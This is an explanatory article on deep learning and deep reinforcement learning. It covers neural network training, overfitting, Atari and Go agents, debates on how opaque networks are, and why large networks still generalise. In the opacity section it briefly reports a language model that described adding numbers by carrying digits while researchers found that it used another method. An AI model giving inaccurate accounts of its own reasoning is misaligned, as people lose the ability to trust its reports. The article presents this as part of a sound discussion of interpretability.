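# Deep learning and deep reinforcement learning: opacity, overfitting and the limits of understanding

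## What are deep learning and deep reinforcement learning?

Deep learning is a way of programming computers with examples instead of hand-written rules. To recognise a cat or translate a sentence, engineers set up a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure tunes those numbers until the function's outputs match a large stock of examples. The function is a neural network, and "deep" refers to its many layers. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and receives a score for the results, without seeing the correct answers. Deep reinforcement learning combines the two methods. A deep network picks the actions, or estimates how good they are, and the training procedure uses the scores to tune the network. Most of the well-known AI results of the 2010s used these methods, and today's language models still do.

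### Networks, loss and gradient descent

A neuron, the basic unit of a network, multiplies each of its inputs by a number (a weight), adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice of function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. With inputs 1 and 3 and weights 2 and −0.5, the sum is 0.5 and so is the output. If the second weight is −1 instead, the sum is −1 and the output is 0. A layer is a row of neurons that receive the same inputs, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without the nonlinear function, a hundred layers could compute nothing that one layer couldn't, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The weights, together with a constant that each neuron usually adds to its sum, are the network's parameters.

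A network's parameters start at random values, so its outputs are useless before training. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are, and gradient descent is the procedure for lowering it. A network with one weight, w, is enough to show how this works. Suppose the network predicts wx, the input x is 2, the right answer is 6, and w starts at 1.

The prediction is then 2, which is 4 too low, and the squared error, used here as the loss, is 16. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes. For this loss it equals 2x(wx − 6), or 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16, and the minus sign means that a slightly larger w would give a smaller loss. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a step size and subtracts the result from the weight. With a step size of 0.1, the new w is 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6. The prediction rises to 5.2 and the loss drops to 0.64. A second step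 brings w to 2.92, and later steps bring it closer to 3, the exact solution. A step size of 0.3 would have overshot, taking w to 5.8 and raising the loss to 31.36.

A weight in an early layer affects the loss only through the layers after it. The backpropagation algorithm calculates these indirect effects. It first calculates how the loss depends on the last layer's outputs, then uses the chain rule of calculus to work backward one layer at a time to the input. One backward pass gives a gradient for every weight. Engineers usually average the gradients over a small random batch of examples and update all the weights at once. They repeat this with new batches, often hundreds of thousands of times, and no one decides at any point what a particular weight should stand for.

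### Training error and test error

A network's low loss on the examples it was trained on is weak evidence that it will perform well on new ones, since it might have fitted the quirks of those examples along with their general pattern. Researchers therefore split their data into a training set, which they use for gradient descent, and a test set, which they use only to measure the result. Generalisation means performing well on examples outside the training set. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, defines overfitting as fitting the training data more closely than the underlying distribution from which the data came. The usual symptom is a test error well above the training error. Underfitting is the opposite problem, in which the model performs badly even on its training set.

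AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, gives a clear example of overfitting. One of its networks predicted the winner from a board position. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, first trained it on complete games between people. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same winner, so the network could do well by memorising how each game had ended. The researchers then generated 30 million new positions, each from a different game, and trained the network on those. The table gives the mean squared errors from both attempts, below an invented row for a model that underfits.

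| Model | Training error | Test error | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 0.45 | 0.46 | Underfitting: poor on both sets |
| AlphaGo's network, complete human games | 0.19 | 0.37 | Overfitting: good on the training set, much worse on the test set |
| AlphaGo's network, one position per game | 0.226 | 0.234 | Good generalisation: low errors, nearly equal |

Of the two real networks, the better one has the higher training error. More varied data fixed the problem in this case. The classical advice for overfitting was to use a smaller or simpler model, but Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* points out that deep networks complicate that advice because they are typically flexible enough to fit every training example perfectly. A separate literature studies why such large networks so often generalise anyway.

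The standard set-up assumes that training and test examples come independently from the same distribution, so a good test score is evidence about that distribution only. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. If a hospital trains a network on images from one scanner and then buys a different one, the old test score may no longer apply, even if the network never overfitted in the sense above.

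### Learning from reward

Training on examples with known answers is called supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, the learning program, or agent, is not given the correct answers. It takes an action in its current situation, called the state, and the environment returns a new state and a number, called the reward. In a video game, the state is roughly what the screen shows, the actions are joystick movements, and the reward is the change in score. The rule the agent uses to choose actions is called its policy.

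Training aims to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the whole run. Later rewards are usually discounted by multiplying them by a factor γ, slightly below 1, once for each time step of delay. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on. The action value, Q(s, a), is the same quantity for taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. If the agent had all the action values, it could follow the best policy without further planning by picking the action with the highest Q in each state.

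Q-learning is a method for estimating these numbers from experience. In its simplest form the agent keeps a table with an entry for every pair of state and action. Suppose it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. It then updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is taken over all the actions a′ available in the new state, and α is a step size. The first two terms in the brackets add the reward received to the discounted value of the best next move, which gives a new estimate of the action's value. The update moves the old entry part of the way towards this estimate. If the old entry is 2, the reward 1, the best entry for the next state 5, γ 0.9 and α 0.1, the new estimate is 5.5 and the entry goes from 2 to 2.35. Over many games, value spreads backwards from the rewards to the moves that led to them. The agent also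 has to make some random moves, or it would never find out which actions its current table rates too low.

A table doesn't work for anything like a video game. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the approach impractical because it estimates each sequence of screens and actions separately, with no generalisation from one to another. Their network took in the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and with the colour removed, but that still made 28,224 numbers, and almost no input of that size comes up twice.

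They therefore replaced the table with a deep network that takes the screens as input and outputs an estimated value for each possible action. The bracket in the update rule becomes an error like the one in the worked example, and gradient descent lowers its square. What the network learns from one screen now carries over to similar screens it has not been trained on. But an update for one screen also shifts the estimates for all the others, including the estimates used as targets, which is one reason deep reinforcement learning can be unstable.

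### From AlexNet to AlphaZero

The modern period of deep learning is usually dated from a 2012 image-recognition contest in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection labelled by people. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) entered a network, later known as AlexNet, which they described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained it on the raw pixels of 1.2 million images, with one label each, and gave it no description of what any object looks like. Its design did include the helpful assumption that the same pattern can appear anywhere in an image. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position, so it can detect a pattern learned in one corner anywhere else.

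The contest counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. The winning entry had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. It averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger ImageNet collection. The single network that the paper describes had an error rate of 18.2%, which would still have won easily.

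AlexNet had eight layers of weights and 60 million parameters, and overfitting was a serious problem. Its designers estimated that each label supplied about 10 bits of information, far too little to determine so many parameters. They enlarged the training set with shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures. They also used dropout, which switches off each neuron in certain layers with probability one half each time the network processes an example, so that no neuron can depend on the presence of particular others. Training took five or six days on two graphics processors. By the end, the first layer had learned filters for edges at various angles and for blobs of colour, which nobody had designed.

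In a prologue for the paper's republication, Krizhevsky and his co-authors recall that a leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, another pioneer of such networks, on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. They reply that, given enough data and computing power, learning scales better than careful hand-engineering. The contest supported that claim about performance, but the reply doesn't address the reviewers' complaint about insight.

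The London company DeepMind applied the same type of network to reinforcement learning. In the 2013 paper, Mnih and colleagues trained their deep Q-network on seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s and 1980s. It beat earlier learning methods on six of them and an expert human player on three. It averaged 168 points in Breakout against the human's 31, but only 1,705 in Seaquest against the human's 28,010. The games where it fell furthest behind needed long-term strategies.

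*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) extended the test to 49 games. The agent received the pixels, the score and the number of available actions, but no information about what each action did. It learned from random samples of its stored past experience, to avoid always training on runs of nearly identical screens, and its training targets came from a copy of the network that stayed fixed between periodic updates. It outperformed the best existing methods on 43 games and reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) describes how the agent learned in Breakout to dig a tunnel through one end of the brick wall so that the ball would bounce around behind it and knock out bricks from the back, although no part of the reward was specifically for tunnels. The agent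 still could not master Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long-range planning.

"The agent" here refers loosely to a set of networks, one for each game, all with the same design and training procedure. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained for one game could not play another well.

DeepMind's next target was Go, where a player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, far too many for exhaustive search. Silver and colleagues started AlphaGo with a description of the board that included some hand-chosen features, and with 30 million positions from games between people on an internet server. A 13-layer policy network first learned to predict the human move, and got it right 57% of the time on the test set. A copy of this network then improved through reinforcement learning, playing against earlier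 versions of itself for a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. It then played against itself to produce another 30 million positions, which were used to train the network that predicts the winner.

During games, AlphaGo combined these networks with a search that simulated many continuations, focusing on moves that looked both likely and good. The search worked better with the network trained to imitate people than with the stronger network trained to win. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because human players consider a wider range of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning had focused on the single best one.

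AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and, in October 2015, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol 4–1. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) describes Lee as the best player of the previous decade. AlphaGo lost the fourth game because Lee played a brilliant move, the 78th, and AlphaGo made a mistake in reply.

Its successor, AlphaZero, did not use human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it started from random play, given only the rules. A single network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's outcome. A search guided by the network chooses the moves. After each game, gradient descent adjusts the network so that its outcome estimates come closer to the actual result and its move probabilities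 closer to those the search produced. Because the search plays better than the network alone, each round of training moves the network towards stronger play. Training took no human expertise, but it required 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games and 64 more to train the network.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report the full results for AlphaZero in *AlphaZero*. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program that relied on hand-written rules for judging positions, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the leading program for shogi (Japanese chess), and 61% against AlphaGo Zero, an earlier self-taught Go program. It examined about 60 thousand chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. It also gave up pieces early for advantages that came much later, and professional players found this style unlike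 that of any earlier engine. Each game again had its own separately trained network, and Silver, Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that systems very skilled at one task often fail when the task changes even slightly.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained more like AlphaGo than AlphaZero, because they learn from human material first. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, and its loss is low when it assigned a high probability to what actually came next. Developers then train it further with reinforcement learning, where the reward may come from people's judgements of its answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. ChatGPT drew an estimated 100 million visitors in January 2023, two months after its launch. In October 2026 Similarweb, a company that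 measures internet traffic, ranked ChatGPT's site fifth in the world by number of visits.

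## In what sense are neural networks opaque?

People often call a neural network a "black box", an engineer's term for a device whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are not. A system is opaque if people lack an understandable account of how it gets from input to output. There may be several reasons for this, some of which have nothing to do with neural networks.

### Secrecy, training and complexity

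Burrell (2016), in *How the machine ‘thinks’*, distinguished three forms of opacity in the algorithms behind credit scoring, spam filters and search engines. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state, as when a bank won't tell a rejected customer how its scoring program works. The second is a lack of technical training. Most customers couldn't read the bank's code even if the bank published it. The third affects even experts with full access, and Burrell traces it to a mismatch between the mathematics and human reasoning. Training adjusts millions of numbers together, whereas a loan officer considers a few named factors, such as income and missed payments.

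A network's complexity can make it opaque even to a machine learning specialist who has access to its weights. Several developers of language models publish their weights, although they may still withhold the training data. Reading AlexNet's 60 million parameters at one per second, day and night, would take almost two years, and the reader would still have no idea what any of them was for.

Burrell, as quoted on the website DataEthics, concludes that no single tool will solve the problem of opacity and recommends some combination of audits, open-source alternatives and education. These remedies work best against secrecy and people's lack of technical training. An audit can also measure how a complex network behaves, but it does not explain why the network behaves that way.

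Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, describes plans at the Large Hadron Collider to let deep networks decide which particle collisions to keep. One of the collider's detectors registers 600 million collisions a second, and the software discards all but about 100. Physicists could inspect every part of such a network, but it would be too complex for them to reconstruct why it kept one collision and discarded another. Some physicists called the change "a nightmare". Discarded collisions can't be recovered, so a systematic mistake could delete the events that would reveal the mistake.

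### A network that steered by the grass

A much smaller network shows what this ignorance is like in practice. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016) describes how Dean Pomerleau, a robotics graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a computer to drive a Humvee in 1991. He would drive for a few minutes while a neural network learned to match his steering to the view from a camera, then let the network take over. This went well until the Humvee approached a bridge and suddenly swerved to one side. Pomerleau grabbed the wheel just in time to avoid a crash.

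Pomerleau had programmed the system and had access to every weight, but still couldn't look up the cause. An ordinary program might have contained a few lines of code for finding the edge of the road, but a network spreads what it has learned over many unlabeled connections. The computer scientist Pierre Baldi compares this to human memory, in which the first digit of your phone number is probably stored across a bunch of synapses, near the other digits, rather than in one definite place.

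Back in the laboratory, Pomerleau tested how the network responded to many different images and found that it had been using the grassy roadsides, which the bridge lacked, to judge the road's direction. This explanation fits in one sentence and requires no mathematics. It also made new predictions possible, such as trouble on other roads without grass beside them. Pomerleau could not have made those predictions by looking at the weights, although they had been available from the start.

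### What would an observer have to know?

The philosopher Paul Humphreys developed a definition of opacity for computer simulations before the deep learning boom. In the 2009 version, a process is "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know every part of it that is relevant to knowledge. A program can therefore be opaque to its user but not to its programmer, and it can stop being opaque to someone who learns more about it. If the person cannot acquire this knowledge, the process is essentially opaque. Boge and the philosopher Paul Grünke added a stronger grade, fundamental opacity, for processes that nobody can know completely. Present ignorance about neural networks is enough to make them epistemically opaque, but it doesn't show that they will remain so.

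It is harder to say which parts of a network are relevant. If every multiplication is relevant, nobody knows all the relevant parts of a large network, but the same is true of a weather forecast or a big spreadsheet. Humphreys also described opaque processes as too fast for people to follow in detail. Creel objects that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, yet people can still understand it afterwards.

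Examining the steps afterwards may help less with language models. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) points out that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps behind an output as the model produces it, and that it is far from obvious that they could always do so later. Nor can they rely on asking the model, which has no access to its own internal workings. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges gives the example of a language model that was asked how it had added two numbers. It answered that it had carried the digits in the usual way, but researchers who traced its internal activity found that it had used a different method.

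Creel replaces the single notion of opacity with three kinds of transparency, and a system can have one without the others. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a program carries out, that is, the high-level rules it uses to turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency means knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data.

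Run transparency is the easiest kind to get for a network with published weights. Anyone with the input and enough computing power can run the network again and record the output of every neuron. Structural transparency is only partial. The code is fairly short, and a programmer can see how it performs the arithmetic of each layer. But Creel also requires an understanding of how the code brings about the result, and reading the code alone doesn't provide this, because the same code could diagnose a disease or identify a dog's breed, depending on the weights.

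The published weights help least with functional transparency. Creel notes that machine learning involves two algorithms. Engineers know the learning algorithm, such as gradient descent, because they wrote it, but nobody wrote the algorithm that the trained network carries out.

Hand-coded programs can also lack functional transparency. Creel's example is climate models, which grow as scientists add modules for clouds, oceans and ice. To make the modules work together, programmers add "kludges", local fixes with no theoretical justification, and the model may no longer follow the algorithm it seems to follow. This kind of opacity is therefore older than deep learning. But climate modelers at least began with an algorithm in mind.

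### The missing level

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which people can understand a system that processes information. He was writing about vision, but the levels also apply to computers, and Creel drew on them. The table shows the three levels for Pomerleau's network and for a language model.

| Marr's level | What it covers | Pomerleau's network | A language model |
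|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | The problem to solve | Steer as the human driver did | Predict the next piece of text; after further training, also earn reward |
| Algorithmic | The information the system uses and what it does with it | Follow the grassy roadside (unknown before Pomerleau's tests) | Mostly unknown |
| Implementation | The machinery that does the work | Weights and arithmetic on a computer in the Humvee | Weights and arithmetic on processors in a data centre |

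People know what is in the top and bottom rows because they chose it, but training fills in the middle row. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls it a strange paradox that researchers understand networks completely at the lowest level, to any precision they like, but have no obvious way to get from there to high-level understanding. Philosophers would say that the high-level facts "supervene" on the low-level ones, meaning that two networks with the same code and weights must carry out the same procedure. Researchers therefore already have all the information about the network itself, but they need a description of it that is short enough to understand and still accurate enough to be useful.

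Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, reaches a similar view by considering whether Humphreys's notion of opacity explains scientists' complaints about machine learning. It explains them only in part. Another cause is that researchers currently lack informative higher-level descriptions of their models.

Such a description might not always exist. Gyges argues that if a system is as optimised as possible, the only correct explanation of what it does is the whole system, which may be too big for anyone to hold in mind. This is a serious possibility for some of what language models do. But an incomplete explanation can still be useful. "It follows the grass" leaves out nearly everything about Pomerleau's network, but it explains what went wrong on the bridge.

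### Is there really a mystery?

Some researchers reject this way of talking. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) argue that it is "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to apply mysterianism, the view that people cannot understand the human mind, to machines. Engineers know the structure of a neural network because they designed and built it, and they know what it is for and which function it is supposed to approximate. On this view, "understanding" in such debates is not a technical term, and talk of mystery helps to sell AI. Guest and colleagues add that all computational systems, from pendulums to databases, can behave in ways that people cannot predict or control, yet experts still grasp them.

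Guest and colleagues are right that unpredictability doesn't prove a lack of understanding. A double pendulum, in which one rod swings from the end of another, soon becomes impossible to predict, but physicists know its equations of motion and can explain why their predictions fail. Pomerleau, by contrast, didn't know what the network was responding to, and finding out improved his predictions. Guest and colleagues are also right that "nobody knows how this works" doesn't imply "nobody could know" or "it must have a mind".

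Their argument from single units is weaker. If experts understand how one artificial neuron works, they ask, what changes when there are hundreds or thousands? Even a very small network can compute something that a single neuron can't. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A single neuron of the type that turns negative sums into zero can't do this. With weights a and b and a constant c, its sums for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are a + c and b + c. Both must equal 1, so they add up to 2. Its sums for (0, 0) and (1, 1) are c and a + b + c, and both must be zero or less. But each pair of sums adds up to a + b + 2c, which can't be 2 and also zero or less.

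Three neurons can compute the rule "one but not both" for two inputs that are each 0 or 1. Neuron A adds the inputs. Neuron B adds them and subtracts 1, so its output is above zero only if both inputs are 1. The output neuron takes A's output and subtracts twice B's. For (1, 0) this gives 1 − 0 = 1, and for (1, 1) it gives 2 − 2 = 0. No single neuron follows the rule, which depends on how the three are connected. It can be worked out by eye from a handful of weights, but not from a billion.

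Guest and colleagues concede that people don't understand one thing about networks, which is the compressed data the networks store. In their view, networks are statistical models and so can only provide correlations. Computer scientists who favour Marr's levels reply that compression needs an algorithm, and that the data don't determine which one. A network trained on a million sums might store many of the answers separately or contain a general method for adding. Either network could do well on the training sums, but only the one with the general method would be reliable on new ones.

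Pomerleau's case supports this reply even if networks learn only correlations. His network had learned one between the position of the grass and the right way to steer. The road was also a good guide, and as long as the two agreed, no one could tell from the training images alone which one the network was using.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, seem to agree with Guest and colleagues when they say that the learning process has no hidden parts, since researchers can record every weight, output and gradient, and that the main challenge is "not opacity, but complexity". Yet they also call deep learning a famously black-box method and describe current understanding of it as primitive. These statements are compatible because they use "opacity" to mean concealment, while Burrell counts complexity that an expert with full access cannot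 understand as a form of opacity. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, makes much the same point without using the word. Physicists' equations may misdescribe the objects they study, but a neural network is fully specified by mathematics and code, so prediction is limited mostly by how intelligible the network is.

Most of this dispute is about the word "understand". Nobody disputes that engineers know the arithmetic and the training objective, or that large networks still surprise them. That knowledge may count as understanding for someone who wants to know what sort of machine a neural network is, but not for someone who wants to know whether the Humvee will get across the bridge. The two sides also disagree about a matter of fact, which is whether trained networks contain general procedures or only stored correlations. To settle that, researchers have to examine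 particular networks, and the answer may vary from one to the next.

Philosophers have not settled on a common framework either. Beisbart (2026), in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, says that the study of AI as a source and an object of knowledge is not yet an established field. The entry organises the debate about opacity around what opacity is, where it comes from, why reducing it is valuable, how to reduce it, and how much success to expect. It also separates two things computer scientists struggle to explain: why a system gives a certain output for a certain input, and why some models do so well on new data. A full account of a trained network's algorithm would answer only the first question. Pomerleau found that his network followed the grass, but that doesn't explain why training led it to follow the grass rather than the road.

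## Why do networks that can memorise their data still generalise?

Statistical theory gave good reasons to expect very large networks to do badly on new examples. A model with more parameters than training examples can often fit those examples perfectly in many different ways, and some of these fits are useless on new examples.

### The classical expectation

A model's capacity is roughly the variety of labellings it could fit by adjusting its parameters. For example, a model that can only draw one straight line between red and blue points on a sheet of paper can separate three points whatever their colours, provided they don't all lie on one line. With four points at the corners of a square, it fails if diagonally opposite corners share a colour and neighbours differ. The VC dimension, a standard measure of capacity, is the size of the largest set of points for which a model can fit every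 labelling. It is three for a straight line, and for a neural network it generally grows with the number of weights.

According to statistical learning theory, if a model has limited capacity and enough training data, its training error is probably close to its true error (its error rate on new examples from the same source), and this holds for all its possible parameter settings at once. Lower capacity gives a stronger guarantee. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, stress that the guarantee holds whatever the source is like, as long as it supplies all the examples independently. But the guarantee does not hold for a model flexible enough to fit anything, because its training error would be low whether or not there was a pattern to find.

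The bias-variance trade-off is another way to describe the same danger. Suppose researchers train one type of model on many different training sets and compare the trained models' predictions for a single new example. Bias is the difference between the average prediction and the right answer. Variance measures how widely the predictions scatter around their average. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, plus any noise in the answer. If the right answer is 10, a rigid model that always predicts 7 has a squared error of 9, all from bias. A flexible model that predicts 6 half the time and 14 the other half has no bias, but its variance gives it a squared error of 16.

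Increasing a model's capacity usually reduces bias and increases variance. Statisticians therefore expected test error to fall as models grew and then rise again, in a U-shaped curve. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a standard textbook's warning that a model which fits its training examples perfectly "will typically generalize poorly".

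### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how badly this expectation fits deep networks. They used ImageNet and CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small colour photographs for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. The researchers trained standard networks on the correct labels, then replaced every training label with one drawn at random and trained the networks again without retuning the training settings. A frog might now be labelled "truck", and nothing in the picture could help a network predict that.

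| Network and data | Training labels | Regularisation | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Correct | Random crops, weight decay | 100% | 89.05% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Correct | None | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Random | None | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | Correct | None | 100% | 76.07% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | Random | None | 99.82% | 9.86% |
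| Inception v3, ImageNet | Correct | Data augmentation, dropout, weight decay | 92.18% | 77.84% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | Correct | None | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | Random | None | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Guessing would give a test accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. The networks had memorised almost all the random labels and learned nothing useful from them. Training took longer than with correct labels, but only by a small constant factor.

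Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks still fitted every training set perfectly, but test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, up to 90%, the error rate expected from guessing. At intermediate levels, a network could memorise the false labels and still learn something from the correct ones. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels, and began to do so sooner than with real photographs given random labels, possibly because random images differ more from one another.

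Regularisation means measures against overfitting. This experiment used dropout, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3 percentage points for the small Inception network on CIFAR-10 and by 18 points for the larger one on ImageNet. Data augmentation alone raised the ImageNet figure from 59.80% to 72.95%. These differences are large in practice, but an unregularised network that gets 59.80% right among 1,000 classes is still generalising. Regularisation didn't reliably prevent memorisation either. With dropout and weight decay, the ImageNet network still fitted 91% of the random labels, although the small AlexNet failed to fit random labels with weight decay.

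Memorising a training set takes surprisingly few parameters. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. First, d weights turn each example into a single number, which puts the examples in order. Each of n neurons has a threshold just below one example's number, so it outputs zero for every earlier example. Only the first neuron affects the first example, so its output weight can be set to give the right label. The second neuron's output weight then corrects the second example without changing the first, and so on. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this takes 102,352 weights, while the small Inception network had 1,649,402.

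### What the experiment rules out

Gradient descent found parameter values that fitted the random labels, so these networks could memorise in practice. This rules out the explanation that they generalised well because gradient descent reached only a small and simple subset of the possible values, which would have given even a network with millions of parameters a low effective capacity. Each network's design, size and training settings were the same for correct and random labels, so none of these can by itself explain why the networks generalised well from the correct ones.

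The same goes for any measure that doesn't depend on the actual labels. Rademacher complexity measures how well a model can fit labels chosen by coin flips. These networks can fit them almost perfectly, so the resulting guarantee is worthless. Uniform stability measures how much replacing one training example could change the result of training, whatever the labels are, so it can't distinguish training on real labels from training on random ones either.

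The experiment doesn't rule out explanations that involve the data as well as the network. For example, training might tend to find a simple function when one fits the data, as one may when the labels are correct, and a complicated function only when no simpler one fits. The experiment doesn't contradict the classical theorems either. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that these theorems guarantee good results for low-capacity models on any source of data, which doesn't imply that a high-capacity model must fail on every source. The experiment also shows only that networks trained on correct labels could memorise them, not that they do.

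When some of the labels are wrong, networks seem to learn the real pattern first. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, tracked several networks trained on partly corrupted labels. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images rose early in training, peaked and then fell as the networks fitted the false labels. The networks still held some useful information, since a simple classifier built from an inner layer's activity and the same corrupted labels was often more accurate than the network itself. In many cases, Ketha and Ramaswamy could improve a network by editing its last layer, with no further training. Some of this information didn't come from training, since the simple classifier scored well above chance even on networks with random weights.

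### Double descent

If large models can generalise after a perfect fit, the U-shaped curve must be incomplete. Belkin and colleagues extended it by testing models much larger than needed to fit their training data. In one experiment they trained two-layer networks on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. They left the first layer's weights random and trained only the second layer, which made the number of adjustable parameters easy to control. Test error first followed the U-shaped curve, falling and then rising to a peak at 10,000 parameters, where the model could only just fit every example and classified new digits no better than chance. As the model grew further, test error fell again, eventually below the lowest point of the U. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent and also found it in fully trained two-layer networks and in random forests, which average the outputs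 of many decision trees.

They hadn't discovered the peak, however. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites work from 1989 onwards.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same pattern in modern image networks and in translation models. They located the peak with a quantity called effective model complexity, which is the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. Test error tends to peak when this number is about equal to the size of the training set. Longer training raises the effective complexity, so a large network can also go through double descent as it trains. Test error falls, rises as the network starts to fit everything, and then falls again. (Networks that learn modular addition show a more extreme delay, generalising long after they have fitted their training data.)

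More data can even make a model worse, by moving the peak in test error. Nakkiran and colleagues found translation models that did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000, because they could only just fit the larger set.

Their explanation is that a model at the threshold has effectively only one way to fit the data, so fitting even a few wrong labels distorts the function everywhere. A much larger model has many ways to fit the same data, and some of them fit the wrong labels with little damage elsewhere. Consistent with this, label errors make the peak larger. With correct labels, Nakkiran and colleagues often saw only a plateau on CIFAR-10, but did see a peak on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) reports no double descent over training time on CIFAR-10 when fewer than 2.5% of the labels were wrong.

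*Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) tests this more directly by averaging the predictions of many networks. Networks trained on entirely random CIFAR-10 labels had a test loss of 8.66 near the peak, because they made confident wrong predictions. The researchers then sampled many plausible networks by adding noise to gradient descent. Averaging their predicted probabilities gave a loss of 2.30, the same as assigning each of the ten classes a probability of 10%. With 20% random labels, the averaged predictions showed no pronounced peak either. Much of the peak therefore seems to come from relying on a single fitted network when others would have fitted about as well and predicted something different. Cheng and Spiegel still say the general cause of double descent is not well understood.

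Part of the apparent conflict with the U-curve comes from measuring complexity by the number of parameters. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) presents evidence that bigger networks don't necessarily learn more complex functions on unseen examples, which would make the second descent compatible with the U-curve. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) suggests that one of the original results for fully trained networks may be an artefact, because the second descent began exactly where the scheme for setting the starting weights changed. The same paper supports double descent in models with fixed features, such as those with a random first layer.

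Practitioners may never see the peak. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), it generally doesn't appear in the language-model studies behind scaling laws, possibly because developers stop training early enough to avoid it.

### A case that can be solved by hand

Linear regression predicts an output by multiplying each input feature by a weight and adding up the results. It is simple enough to show why a perfect fit can be harmless and why the fit that generalises worst comes at the threshold.

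A linear model fits a training example with features (2, 1) and output 5 exactly if its weights satisfy 2w₁ + w₂ = 5. Many weights do, including (2, 1), (2.5, 0) and (0, 5). Gradient descent changes the weights by a multiple of (2, 1) at every step, because the gradient of the squared error is always a multiple of the input. If it starts from (0, 0), it can therefore only reach multiples of (2, 1), and the only multiple that fits is (2, 1). This is also the solution with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights, which is 5, compared with 6.25 for (2.5, 0) and 25 for (0, 5). The same argument works for any number of examples. Researchers call this implicit regularisation because the training objective doesn't include a penalty for large weights.

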